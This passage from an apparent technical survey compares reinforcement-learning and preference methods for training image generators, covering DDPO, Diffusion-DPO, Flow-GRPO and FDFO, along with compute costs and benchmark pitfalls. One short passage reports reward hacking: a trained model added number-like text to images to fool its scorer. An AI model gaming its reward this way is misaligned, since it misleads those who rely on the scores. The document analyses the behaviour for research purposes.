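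One round of DDPO generates 256 images in 50 steps each and scores them. It then normalizes each score by subtracting the running average of past scores for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. If an image scores 7 for a prompt with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, all 50 steps get an advantage of 2. These running statistics replace PPO's critic. The more effective version of DDPO makes four updates per round with PPO's clipped objective, using a clip range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2.

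Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which applies the ordinary denoising loss to the model's own images and gives high-scoring images more weight. This method resembles RAFT for language models. With the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks tested (small file size, large file size and aesthetic quality). The regression also trained on less recent images, since it generated 10,000 per round. Sampling more often helped up to a point, but the regression never matched DDPO.

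The policy can exploit an image scorer just as it can exploit a reward model for text. Black and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether images showed the requested number of animals. The model trained with DDPO learned to add text resembling the number to the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, still presents denoising as a sequence of actions, but it describes the rewards as verifiable even when they come from automated evaluators. A learned evaluator's score isn't verifiable in the way a passed software test is.

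### Diffusion-DPO

DPO compares the log-probabilities of two finished outputs. A language model can produce a given answer only by writing its tokens in order, but a diffusion model can produce a given image through countless sequences of noisy images. The image's probability is an integral over all these sequences, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls intractable.

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies DPO to whole denoising paths. The probability of a path is a product over steps, so the log-ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's is a sum over steps, just as it is a sum over tokens in a language model. But preference datasets contain only finished images, and the paths the model would have taken to reach them are intractable to compute. Diffusion-DPO therefore adds fresh noise to each finished image, as in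 ordinary diffusion training, and treats the noisy image as a point on that image's path.

It then trains on one randomly chosen step instead of the full sum. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this relies on Jensen's inequality. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average of the single-step losses is at least as large as the loss applied to the average step. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the path loss.

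Finally, since each step is Gaussian, squared errors in the predicted noise can replace its log-probabilities. For an image $x_0$ with added noise $\epsilon$, let

$$s_\theta(x_0)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the policy and the reference model. This is negative when the policy denoises the image better than the reference model does. In the form given by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, the loss is

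$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big(s_\theta(x_0^w)-s_\theta(x_0^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

for a preferred image $x_0^w$ and a rejected image $x_0^l$. The coefficient $\beta$ here absorbs the number of steps and a weight for the noise level, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out separately. Values of $\beta$ from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

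Suppose training has lowered the error on the preferred image from 0.12 to 0.10 and raised the error on the rejected one from 0.14 to 0.15. The first change minus the second is $-0.03$. With $\beta=20$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6)\approx0.44$, down from 0.69 before training.

The loss would be the same if the errors had risen to 0.15 and 0.20, even though the policy would then be worse at denoising both images. DPO for text has the same weakness.

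Lu and colleagues object to the fresh noise because the starting noise determines the image in a flow model, so noise drawn independently puts the training example on a path that the model would not have followed. Their method stores the starting noise with each generated image and interpolates between the two, which works because the paths of these models are nearly straight. It also replaces the error in predicted noise with the error in predicted velocity. The method can't use existing datasets that contain only images, so Lu and colleagues had the model generate image pairs for 20,000 prompts and labelled them with a reward model.

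D3PO, another variant, takes the noisy images from the model's own sampling process, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). This also avoids the mismatch, but it requires running the denoising steps.

### How Flow-GRPO makes sampling random

A flow model's sampler adds no noise after the start, so each step has only one possible outcome. This leaves no spread of actions to learn from and no log-probability to differentiate. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one. Individual paths change, but the distribution of images at each noise level (the *marginal distribution*) stays the same.

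In the notation above, one step becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon_\theta+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;z,\qquad \hat\epsilon_\theta=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. The third term removes some of the old noise, and the last term adds new noise to compensate. The first three terms are the mean of a Gaussian distribution, so each step again has a computable probability.

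In the earlier example, with $\sigma_t=0.7$, the deterministic step gave 0.32. The random step draws from a distribution with a mean of about 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

The two samplers match exactly only for infinitely small steps. At $t=0.4$, the noise in the image should have a standard deviation of 0.40, but this step leaves about 0.415. McAllister and colleagues criticise the sampler for such discrepancies, because the image's noise level then differs slightly from the level given to the network.

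With a random sampler, Flow-GRPO can treat each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does, and train with GRPO's clipped objective on a group of images for each prompt. Every step of an image shares that image's advantage. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes Flow-GRPO and the similar DanceGRPO as combinations of DDPO's formulation and GRPO. An optional KL penalty limits the distance between the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict.

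Flow-GRPO also saves time by generating its training images in only 10 steps. These images look worse, but their relative scores are still informative, and the finished model can use more steps. *Wan-R1* (2026) applies the same idea to video, with 30 steps in training and 50 in evaluation. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which works on speech, adds noise and trains at only some of the steps, which reduces the work of training but not of generating samples. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) compares groups of nearby deterministic paths instead of using a random sampler.

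Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue that ratio clipping suits these models poorly. If $d$ is the shift in a step's mean since the policy generated the batch, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that step, and $z$ the noise drawn, the log of the probability ratio is

$$\log\rho=\frac{z\cdot d}{\sigma}-\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies at that step, and clipping is supposed to limit this divergence. The first term is random. If the compressed image has 10,000 numbers and each mean has shifted by a thousandth of $\sigma$, the KL divergence is 0.005. The random term has a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 times as large, so whether clipping applies depends mostly on the noise drawn.

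Because the steps are Gaussian, the KL divergence can be computed exactly from predictions that training already makes. Ping and colleagues block an update only if this divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further. Clip ranges are hard to compare between programs, because a program that averages the log-probability over the 10,000 numbers instead of summing it gets a log-ratio 10,000 times smaller.

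### Generators that use tokens

Some image generators are autoregressive, like language models. They produce an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, which a decoder converts into pixels. The language versions of PPO, DPO and GRPO therefore apply directly, with image tokens in place of text tokens. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes hybrids that combine autoregressive and diffusion or flow components. The right loss for a hybrid depends on which component one trains.

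### Compute for one prompt

McAllister and colleagues timed the parts of a training run on an Nvidia H200, using adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 512-by-512-pixel images. With a batch size of 32, the forward pass for one denoising step took 13.2 milliseconds per image and the backward pass took 17.9. The table uses these timings to compare one prompt in a method like Flow-GRPO with one Diffusion-DPO pair. It assumes that the Flow-GRPO-like method generates 24 images in 10 steps each and makes one training pass over every step, while Diffusion-DPO trains on one random step.

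| Work | Flow-GRPO, one prompt | Diffusion-DPO, one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 240 forward passes, 3.2 s | None |
| Reference model | None | 2 forward passes, 0.03 s |
| Training the policy | 240 forward and backward passes, 7.5 s | 2 forward and backward passes, 0.06 s |
| Total | 10.6 s | 0.09 s |

Decoding the 24 images and scoring them with the two reward models in the study would add about 1.6 seconds to the Flow-GRPO figure. A KL penalty would add another 3.2 seconds for running the reference model. The table also leaves out *classifier-free guidance*, a common technique that combines predictions made with and without the prompt, so it needs two forward passes per step.

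Generation takes 30% of Flow-GRPO's 10.6 seconds per prompt, compared with around 70% of the time in many language-model runs, because a denoising step processes the whole image in parallel, just as a training pass does. A faster generation engine would therefore save less time than it would for a language model. Reducing the number of denoising steps saves more because it shortens both generation and training. With 40 steps instead of 10, each prompt would take about 42.5 seconds.

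The totals differ by a factor of 120 because Flow-GRPO trains on 240 denoising steps in this example and Diffusion-DPO trains on two. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much faster either method learns. Both methods take 44.3 milliseconds per trained step, because Flow-GRPO's extra forward pass for generation takes as long as Diffusion-DPO's pass through the reference model.

How much the policy improves per trained step is a separate question. Flow-GRPO trains on images from the current policy, but it gives every step of an image the same score. Diffusion-DPO trains on direct comparisons between two images, but the pairs come from a fixed dataset, and it only roughly estimates the denoising path that led to each image. Producing a pair also takes time. Two images generated in 40 steps take about 1.1 seconds, or 12 times as long as one update on them, though later updates can reuse the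 pair. Comparing how fast the methods learn requires plotting measured quality against total time.

### Finite Difference Flow Optimization

McAllister and colleagues made such plots for Flow-GRPO and their own method, Finite Difference Flow Optimization (FDFO). They argue that Flow-GRPO's updates are noisy because they reinforce the random noise the sampler added at each step. Most of that noise is unrelated to why the image scored well, and they roughly estimate that close to half of the individual updates may reduce the reward.

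FDFO treats the whole sampling process as one action. It generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random changes along the way, so they usually share a layout but differ in details. If the images score 0.7 and 0.5, the difference between them points towards the higher-scoring one. FDFO changes the velocity at every step of both paths in that direction, more strongly when the gap in reward is larger. This assumes that a change to a noisy image has a similar effect on the finished one. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples, but many image-editing methods rely on the same assumption.

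The main comparison used a reward that combined PickScore, a model of human preferences, with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. FDFO reached a chosen reward level 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 steps, and 5 times as fast with 10. Part of this lead came from the software. McAllister and colleagues estimated how long each epoch should take from the timings of its parts, then compared this with the measured time:

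| Method and steps | Estimated seconds per epoch | Measured seconds per epoch | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDFO, 40 | 1,587 | 1,626 | 2.4% |
| Flow-GRPO, 40 | 1,560 | 2,737 | 75.4% |
| FDFO, 10 | 439 | 479 | 9.2% |
| Flow-GRPO, 10 | 412 | 768 | 86.5% |

The official Flow-GRPO code therefore had an overhead of more than 75% in both settings. Using the estimated times for both methods would greatly reduce FDFO's lead, to about 11 times with 40 steps and 3 times with 10.

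Part of the improvement came from a better random sampler, not the new update rule. After 200 epochs, the sampler raised Flow-GRPO's score on a separate test of prompt alignment from 71.1 to 76.7, and switching to FDFO's updates raised it to 82.1. The sampler increased the highest score reached during training by 3.4 points and the new updates by only 0.1, so FDFO's updates mainly made training faster in this test. Later changes, including more prompts per epoch, raised the best score by another 1.2 points.

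McAllister and colleagues say they searched Flow-GRPO's settings extensively and found its defaults close to the best, which makes the baseline fairer than most. They also turned off the KL penalty and guidance in the main runs to make differences between the algorithms easier to see. In these runs, Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like patterns, and FDFO's colours became oversaturated with long training. At equal reward, the two methods had lost about the same amount of diversity.

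Another test compared FDFO with DPO, using PickScore as the reward. After generating 400,000 images, FDFO scored 23.76, which was 0.61 higher than online DPO, the strongest DPO-style baseline. The comparison is based on the number of images generated, so it doesn't show which method took less time.

FDFO can also learn from people without a reward model, since it needs only a choice between two images. One of its designers judged all 3,200 pairs in about four hours, while the model trained on the answers in 50 rounds. The paper shows sample images from this run but no scores.

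## Results and costs for image generation

In image generation, DPO has outperformed GRPO on test prompts that resemble the training prompts, while GRPO has usually done better on prompts that don't. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for text because several image studies evaluate their models with the same automatic scores used to train them.

### Benchmarks and learned scores

GenEval checks whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Its 553 prompts are short, start with "a photo of", and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and matching colours to particular objects. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and fixed rules determine whether the image passes. T2I-CompBench has longer prompts that describe whole scenes. Its scores cover colour, shape, texture, spatial and non-spatial relations, and complex compositions.

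Other scores come from models that predict human preferences. HPS (human preference score), ImageReward and PickScore were trained on people's choices among images made for the same prompt. Papers often report them alongside the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, and the aesthetic score, which rates its appearance.

A score that served as the training reward is weak evidence of quality, because a policy can exploit its scorer. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how far this can distort a comparison between two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One had been trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. The other was untrained and used best-of-16, where a vision-language model picked one of 16 images. People judged an image from each version for 398 new prompts, without knowing which version had made it. Two automatic judges then rated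 the same images. One was a detector with GenEval's rules, much like the training reward, and the other was a vision-language model, much like the picker.

| Judge | Trained model, one image | Untrained model, best-of-16 | Trained model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.9% | 70.4% | 5.5 |
| Detector, similar to the reward | 70.4% | 59.5% | 10.8 |
| Vision-language model, similar to the picker | 76.6% | 77.1% | $-0.5$ |

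The detector doubled the trained model's lead and the vision-language model erased it. The judges' error rates explain why. Of the images that people called correct, the detector passed 89.7% of the trained model's but only 78.9% of the best-of-16 picks. Of those that people called wrong, it passed 9.4% and 13.6%. The pass rates it reports are therefore

$$0.759\times0.897+0.241\times0.094\approx0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.704\times0.789+0.296\times0.136\approx0.60$$

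The vision-language judge passed 95% of the correct images from both best-of-16 selection and the trained model. It also passed 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 picks, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker had ranked each of those wrong picks above 15 other images, so they tended to have errors that such models fail to detect, and a judge that is accurate on random images can therefore be unreliable on selected ones.

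Training on a benchmark can still bring real improvement. Flow-GRPO raised this model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar also tested prompts with everyday objects that the reward's detector cannot recognise, and the share of single images that passed both automatic judges rose from 67.1% to 92.8%.

### DPO against GRPO at equal cost

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo et al., 2025) compares DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator. The paper treats the model's sequence of image tokens as a chain of reasoning steps, although the model produces no written reasoning.

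DPO and GRPO both used the 5,600 training prompts of T2I-CompBench. For DPO, the starting model generated four images per prompt, and the images that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the preference pair. GRPO generated four images per prompt during training, so both methods used the same number of images. They also used the same reward model.

The study used five rewards. Two of them, HPS and ImageReward, are among the preference models above. Two more, UnifiedReward and a fine-tuned outcome reward model (ORM), are multimodal language models that rate images. The fifth was T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools. T2I-CompBench was the in-domain test and GenEval was the out-of-domain test, with results for four of the rewards.

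| Reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 55.1 | 53.1 | | |
| T2I-CompBench's tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

DPO leads in-domain with every reward, by 5.0 points on average, or about 10%. (The paper's text gives 11.53%, which doesn't follow from its table.) The lead is largest, at 7.8 points, when the benchmark's own tools supplied the reward, but that result is little evidence of quality. DPO still leads by 2.0 to 5.9 points with the other four rewards, so using the same tools for training and scoring can't explain the whole difference.

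On GenEval, GRPO leads with all four rewards, but by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. GenEval normally uses four images per prompt, for a total of 2,212. Even if these were all independent tests, the standard error of a score near 79 would be about 0.8 points, and images for the same prompt are not independent. No single gap is convincing, although all four favor GRPO.

The categories differ much more than the totals. The averages below cover the four rewards.

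| GenEval category | Starting model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Position | 76.3 | 72.2 | 80.2 |
| Matching colours to objects | 63.5 | 70.1 | 63.9 |

DPO made the model worse at counting and position but better at colours. The in-domain results show a similar pattern. DPO's largest leads on T2I-CompBench are in shape (10.2 points) and colour (8.4 points), while its lead in spatial relations is 3.1 points. A developer who cares about layout or counts could reasonably prefer GRPO here, even though DPO scores higher on T2I-CompBench.

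DPO and GRPO also cost about the same. With HPS as the reward, Tong and colleagues report about 3.0 GPU-hours for DPO and 2.9 for GRPO, measured on eight A100s. DPO's total consists of 1.5 hours to generate the images, 0.8 to score them and 0.7 to train. DPO had no cost advantage because it had to generate and score its own pairs. If the reported times are really wall-clock times, both totals in GPU-hours are eight times as high and the ratio is unchanged.

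Larger budgets did not change the in-domain order. These runs all used HPS as the reward:

| Setting | Hours, DPO / GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO / GRPO | GenEval, DPO / GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four images per prompt | 3.0 / 2.9 | 53.9 / 50.5 | 77.3 / 79.2 |
| Eight images per prompt | 5.3 / 5.8 | 55.2 / 51.1 | 79.2 / 80.3 |
| Twelve images per prompt | 7.7 / 8.6 | 54.4 / 51.9 | 77.8 / 79.0 |
| Twice as many prompts | 6.0 / 5.8 | 54.1 / 50.7 | 78.9 / 80.3 |
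| Three times as many prompts | 9.0 / 8.8 | 54.3 / 51.1 | 79.3 / 78.2 |
| Two further rounds of training | 9.0 / 8.8 | 55.2 / 51.3 | 78.2 / 78.8 |

With three times the compute, GRPO's best T2I-CompBench score was 51.9, still 2 points below what DPO reached at the basic budget. GRPO's lead on GenEval was less stable and reversed with three times as many prompts. (For DPO with eight images, the paper prints a GenEval score of 55.17, which is its T2I-CompBench score. The six category scores average 79.2.)

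Choosing the best and worst from a larger set of images gives DPO a clearer contrast, but this helped only up to eight images per prompt. With 16, DPO's scores fell to 52.9 and 75.3, which Tong and colleagues attribute to bias from excessive sampling. One possible reason is that the reward model scored the selected images inaccurately, which is also a risk in best-of-N with a large N.

### Online DPO, offline DPO and SFT

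*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared online and offline training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller diffusion model. The offline methods used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two images for a prompt. The online methods generated eight images per prompt, using 10 denoising steps for each, and paired the best with the worst. SFT trained only on the preferred images. The table gives win rates against the original model on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts.

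| Method | PickScore | HPS | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |
| Offline DPO | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| Offline SFT | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| Online SFT | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |

Online DPO beats offline DPO on all five scores. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the distribution shift in offline data, which newly generated pairs avoid.

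The labels differed as well. The online methods ranked the eight images by their average rank across PickScore, HPS, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, the same five scores reported in the table, while offline DPO learned from human choices. The results therefore don't show how much of online DPO's benefit came from fresh images and how much from training on labels that matched the test. Running offline DPO on Pick-a-Pic's pairs, relabelled by the five scorers, would separate the two effects. Online DPO also had to generate 16,384 images for every batch of 2,048 pairs.

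The comparison between offline SFT and offline DPO doesn't have this problem, because both used human choices from the same dataset. SFT led on four of the five scores, by only 0.1 points on PickScore but by more than 10 points on HPS and ImageReward. Offline SFT also came within 1.7 to 6.1 points of online DPO, despite using no rejected images, no reference model and no images generated during training.

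Hu and colleagues attribute offline SFT's advantage over online SFT to better training images. SFT trains a model to imitate the images it is given, and ten-step images are often poor. DPO needs only one image to be better than the other, so it can learn from two poor ones. Results on SDXL, a larger model, are consistent with this explanation. With ten-step images from SDXL, online SFT averaged a 43.1% win rate against the original model, while online DPO averaged 74.2%. Many of Pick-a-Pic's images also came from newer generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so SFT on them partly teaches the model to imitate stronger ones. Offline SFT's advantage would shrink for a model that already makes better images than the dataset contains.

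The paper also concludes that training only on preferred images can't make full use of preference data. Online DPO's results are compatible with this, but offline DPO mostly did worse than SFT even though it also used the rejected images.

SFT and DPO perform more similarly on newer models. Lu and colleagues used both as baselines for the noise-tracking method described in the previous section. The models generated the pairs, and HPS labelled them. The table gives median scores on 3,200 prompts.

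| Model and method | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium, untrained | 22.68 | 30.75 | 1.306 | 5.949 | 33.01 |
| SD3-Medium, SFT | 22.76 | 30.83 | 1.367 | 5.978 | 33.17 |
| SD3-Medium, DPO | 22.74 | 31.13 | 1.353 | 5.988 | 33.24 |
| FLUX, untrained | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 6.299 | 34.05 |
| FLUX, SFT | 23.09 | 29.99 | 1.115 | 6.358 | 34.23 |
| FLUX, DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 6.307 | 34.64 |

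A second set of 7,459 prompts brings the number of comparisons to 20, of which DPO leads in 11 and SFT in 9. DPO is always ahead on HPS, the score used to produce the labels, while SFT is always ahead on PickScore. Both scores are meant to predict human preference, so which method looks better depends on which of the two is used.

Labelling the pairs with a given scorer doesn't always produce the best result on that scorer, however. Lu and colleagues trained FLUX with their method five times, labelling the pairs with a different scorer each time. HPS labels gave the best result on every score except the aesthetic one, beating labels from PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP even on those scorers' own scales. The choice of scorer for the labels can therefore improve results generally, as well as on that scorer's own scale.

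None of these studies compares PPO-style training, DPO and SFT on one diffusion model at a matched compute budget. Tong and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO at matched compute, but on an autoregressive model and without SFT. The other two studies compared SFT with DPO but didn't test GRPO or PPO.

### GPU-hours for diffusion and flow models

| Training run | GPU-hours | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, SD3-Medium | 250 | H800 |
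| Diffusion-DPO, FLUX with adapters | 422 | H800 |
| Noise-tracked DPO, SD3-Medium | 21 | H800 |
| Noise-tracked DPO, FLUX with adapters | 35 | H800 |
| Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward, SD3.5 Medium | about 2,000 | A800 |
| A newer method, same model and GenEval score | about 90 | H100 |

The first four figures come from Lu and colleagues, who report that their method takes one twelfth of the training compute of Diffusion-DPO. The loss can't explain such a large reduction. Both methods run the policy and the reference model on two noisy images per pair, so a training step should take about the same time in each. Most of the difference must come from training for fewer steps or on fewer pairs. The reduction could still be an advantage of the method if the stored noise makes learning faster, but showing that would require plotting quality against GPU-hours for both methods.

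Generating the pairs also takes time, because the recipe makes two images for each of 20,000 prompts, with 50 denoising steps per image. At the speed McAllister and colleagues measured for a similar model, this takes about 7 H200 GPU-hours at 512 by 512 pixels and several times as much at 1,024 by 1,024. That is a small addition to 250 hours but a large one to 21 hours.

Diffusion-DPO raised SD3-Medium's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.69 using 250 GPU-hours, and FLUX's from 0.65 to 0.66 using 422 GPU-hours. Flow-GRPO achieved a much larger gain on SD3.5 Medium, mainly because it trained directly on GenEval's reward, while the DPO runs used HPS labels.

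The 2,000-hour figure for Flow-GRPO is less certain than the others because Bhatnagar took it from a statement by the code repository's owner in the project's issue tracker. The 90-hour figure is a published claim for a newer method that also reached a GenEval score of 0.95.

### When training pays for itself

Best-of-N adds compute to every request, so training becomes the cheaper option once there are enough requests. Suppose training takes $H$ GPU-hours, one image takes $g$ seconds to generate, and the picker takes $s$ seconds to score it. The two options have used the same compute after

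$$M=\frac{3600\,H}{N(g+s)-g}$$

prompts. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 and about 0.04 seconds for the picker. Best-of-16 therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, and one image from the trained model saves 26.95 seconds. Counting an A800 as equal to an A100, 2,000 GPU-hours are 7.2 million seconds, so training pays back after about 267,000 prompts.

The newer method needs considerably fewer prompts to save as much GPU time as its training used. Training took 90 H100 hours. If one H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, that equals 270 A100 hours, which would be recovered after about 36,000 prompts. If H100 and A100 hours count equally, it would take only about 12,000 prompts.

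The break-even point also depends heavily on $N$:

| Training compute (A100 hours) | Break-even against best-of-16 | Break-even against best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 267,000 prompts | 1.3 million prompts |
| 270 | 36,000 prompts | 180,000 prompts |

Best-of-4 is a realistic alternative when an image service shows several images at once, as many do, because the user's judgement then replaces the picker. The formula leaves out the cost of failed runs, tuning and building a reward, all of which raise the break-even point. It also leaves out waiting time, which is shorter with the trained model unless the service generates the 16 images in parallel.

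### Quality at the break-even point

The break-even calculation assumes that both options give equally good images. People preferred the trained model overall in the first comparison above, and it had a similar lead of 6.5 points in a second comparison on new images. These averages combine very different results for prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, and prompts that don't. In the table below, a positive number means that the chosen image from the untrained model was correct more often than one image from the trained model.

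| Who picks, and from how many | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, 8 billion parameters, from 16 | $-5.5$ | $+2.2$ | $-36.7$ |
| Vision-language model, 38 billion parameters, from 16 | $-2.3$ | $+5.6$ | $-34.2$ |
| The two automatic judges, from 8 | $-9.3$ | $+0.3$ | $-48.1$ |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | $+10.0$ | $-40.5$ |

For prompts that don't specify a position, best-of-N matches or beats the trained model, whoever picks the image. A person who looked through up to three images from the untrained model found a correct one for 76.2% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 75.9%. The figures for a person may slightly overstate the untrained model's results, because the same labeller saw its images for a prompt one after another.

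For prompts that specified a position, having a person choose from eight images was far less accurate than generating one image with the trained model. At least one of the eight images was correct for 51.9% of these prompts, while the trained model's single image was correct for 92.4%. Better selection can't close this gap, because nearly half of the prompts had no correct image to choose.

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If $q$ is the share that ask for a position, the first row gives a difference of $2.2(1-q)-36.7q$, which is zero at $q\approx6\%$. Such prompts make up 18% of GenEval and 20% of Bhatnagar's test set, so both favour the trained model more than prompts from users who rarely specify a layout would. The 2.2 points are within sampling error of zero, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

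The untrained model cannot solve some prompts in a practical number of attempts. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, only the trained model solved 20 of the prompts, and only the untrained model solved 3 others. With 1,024 attempts, which took about half an hour of A100 time per prompt, the untrained model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the remaining 10 combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

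The untrained model needs fewer images when the picker is accurate. For prompts that asked for written text in the image, the picker was a text-recognition program that compared the text in each image with the requested words. With this picker, the untrained model needed 5.6 images to match a model that Flow-GRPO had trained on the same kind of reward.

Best-of-N can even beat training when the test differs from the training prompts. Tong and colleagues tested their reward models as pickers for the untrained Janus-Pro, choosing one image from four:

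| Scorer | GenEval after DPO | GenEval after GRPO | GenEval with best-of-4, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 77.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| ImageReward | 77.7 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

With each of these scorers, selecting the best of four images gave better GenEval results than training on the same scorer's outputs. The models were trained on T2I-CompBench's prompts, while selection applied the scorer directly to the GenEval images. The trained model uses less compute per image but is less accurate, so on prompts like GenEval's, no number of images justifies the compute spent on training unless the lower score is acceptable.

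The two approaches can also be combined. In Bhatnagar's tests, using the picker on 16 images from the trained model raised the share that passed both automatic judges from 68.0% to 77.8%. This cost the same per prompt as best-of-16 with the untrained model.

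## Checking one study that covers both text and images

Most of the comparisons so far cover either text or images, but the paper that introduced REBEL covers both with one algorithm. Gao and colleagues claim that REBEL performs at least as well as PPO and DPO in both domains and takes less compute than PPO. REBEL trains the policy to predict the difference in reward between two outputs and has no critic. The paper dates from 2024 and used models that were modest even then, so its scores are out of date. Its comparisons between methods are still worth checking, and two later papers from other groups make that possible for text.

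### Summarisation

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, pairing each model with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries per model with human-written ones. An asterisk marks a win rate copied from another paper.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | |
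| REINFORCE | | | 70.7%* |
| RLOO, two outputs | | | 74.2%* |
| RLOO, four outputs | | | 77.9%* |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6%* |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

REBEL has the highest win rate in every column. At the two smaller model sizes, it leads PPO by 3.4 and 2.8 points. Each method has three seeds, with standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.4 points. A t-test gives p-values of roughly 0.04 and 0.06, so the leads are probably real.

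At 6.9B, REBEL leads four-output RLOO by 0.2 points and PPO by 0.5, while the standard error from 600 prompts is 1.7. Gao and colleagues took the REINFORCE and RLOO figures from Ahmadian and colleagues, and the PPO figure from a study of PPO's implementation details by Huang and colleagues. Ahmadian and colleagues had also run PPO on this task with the same size of Pythia, and it scored only 67.6%. Gao and colleagues made the comparison fairer to PPO by using the stronger result. But the two groups' PPO runs differ by 10 points, so a lead of less than one point over a copied figure is too small to rank the top three methods.

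REBEL also moved further from the starting model than PPO did, with a KL divergence of 32.6 compared with 29.3 at 1.4B parameters, and 29.0 compared with 27.2 at 2.8B. This may account for some of its lead. When Gao and colleagues tracked reward and divergence during training at 2.8B, REBEL and PPO ended up with similar values of both.

In the same runs, the reward score was misleading at 2.8B. DPO's summaries averaged 2.40 on the reward model, slightly above PPO's 2.37, but DPO's win rate was 13.7 points lower. Its divergence was 64.3, more than twice PPO's.

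### How much of the lead over DPO comes from the loss

In this study, DPO trained offline, while REBEL and PPO trained online. Like REBEL, iterative DPO trains on newly generated, scored summaries, but it uses a different loss, so it helps separate the effect of those summaries from the effect of the loss.

At 2.8B, switching from offline to iterative DPO added 9.4 points, and switching from iterative DPO to REBEL added another 7.1. At 1.4B, the two steps added 4.5 and 7.9 points. So the fresh summaries and the reward model produced about 57% of REBEL's lead over offline DPO at 2.8B and 36% at 1.4B. The rest came from REBEL's loss, if REBEL and iterative DPO were equally well tuned.

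That condition is doubtful. REBEL's loss has one setting of its own, $\eta$, which controls how far the policy should move for a given difference in reward. The results at 2.8B, listed here by KL divergence, depend heavily on it:

| $\eta$ | KL divergence | Reward score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 1.37 | 55.5% |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 1.60 | 59.9% |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 1.76 | 62.5% |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 2.44 | 70.2% |

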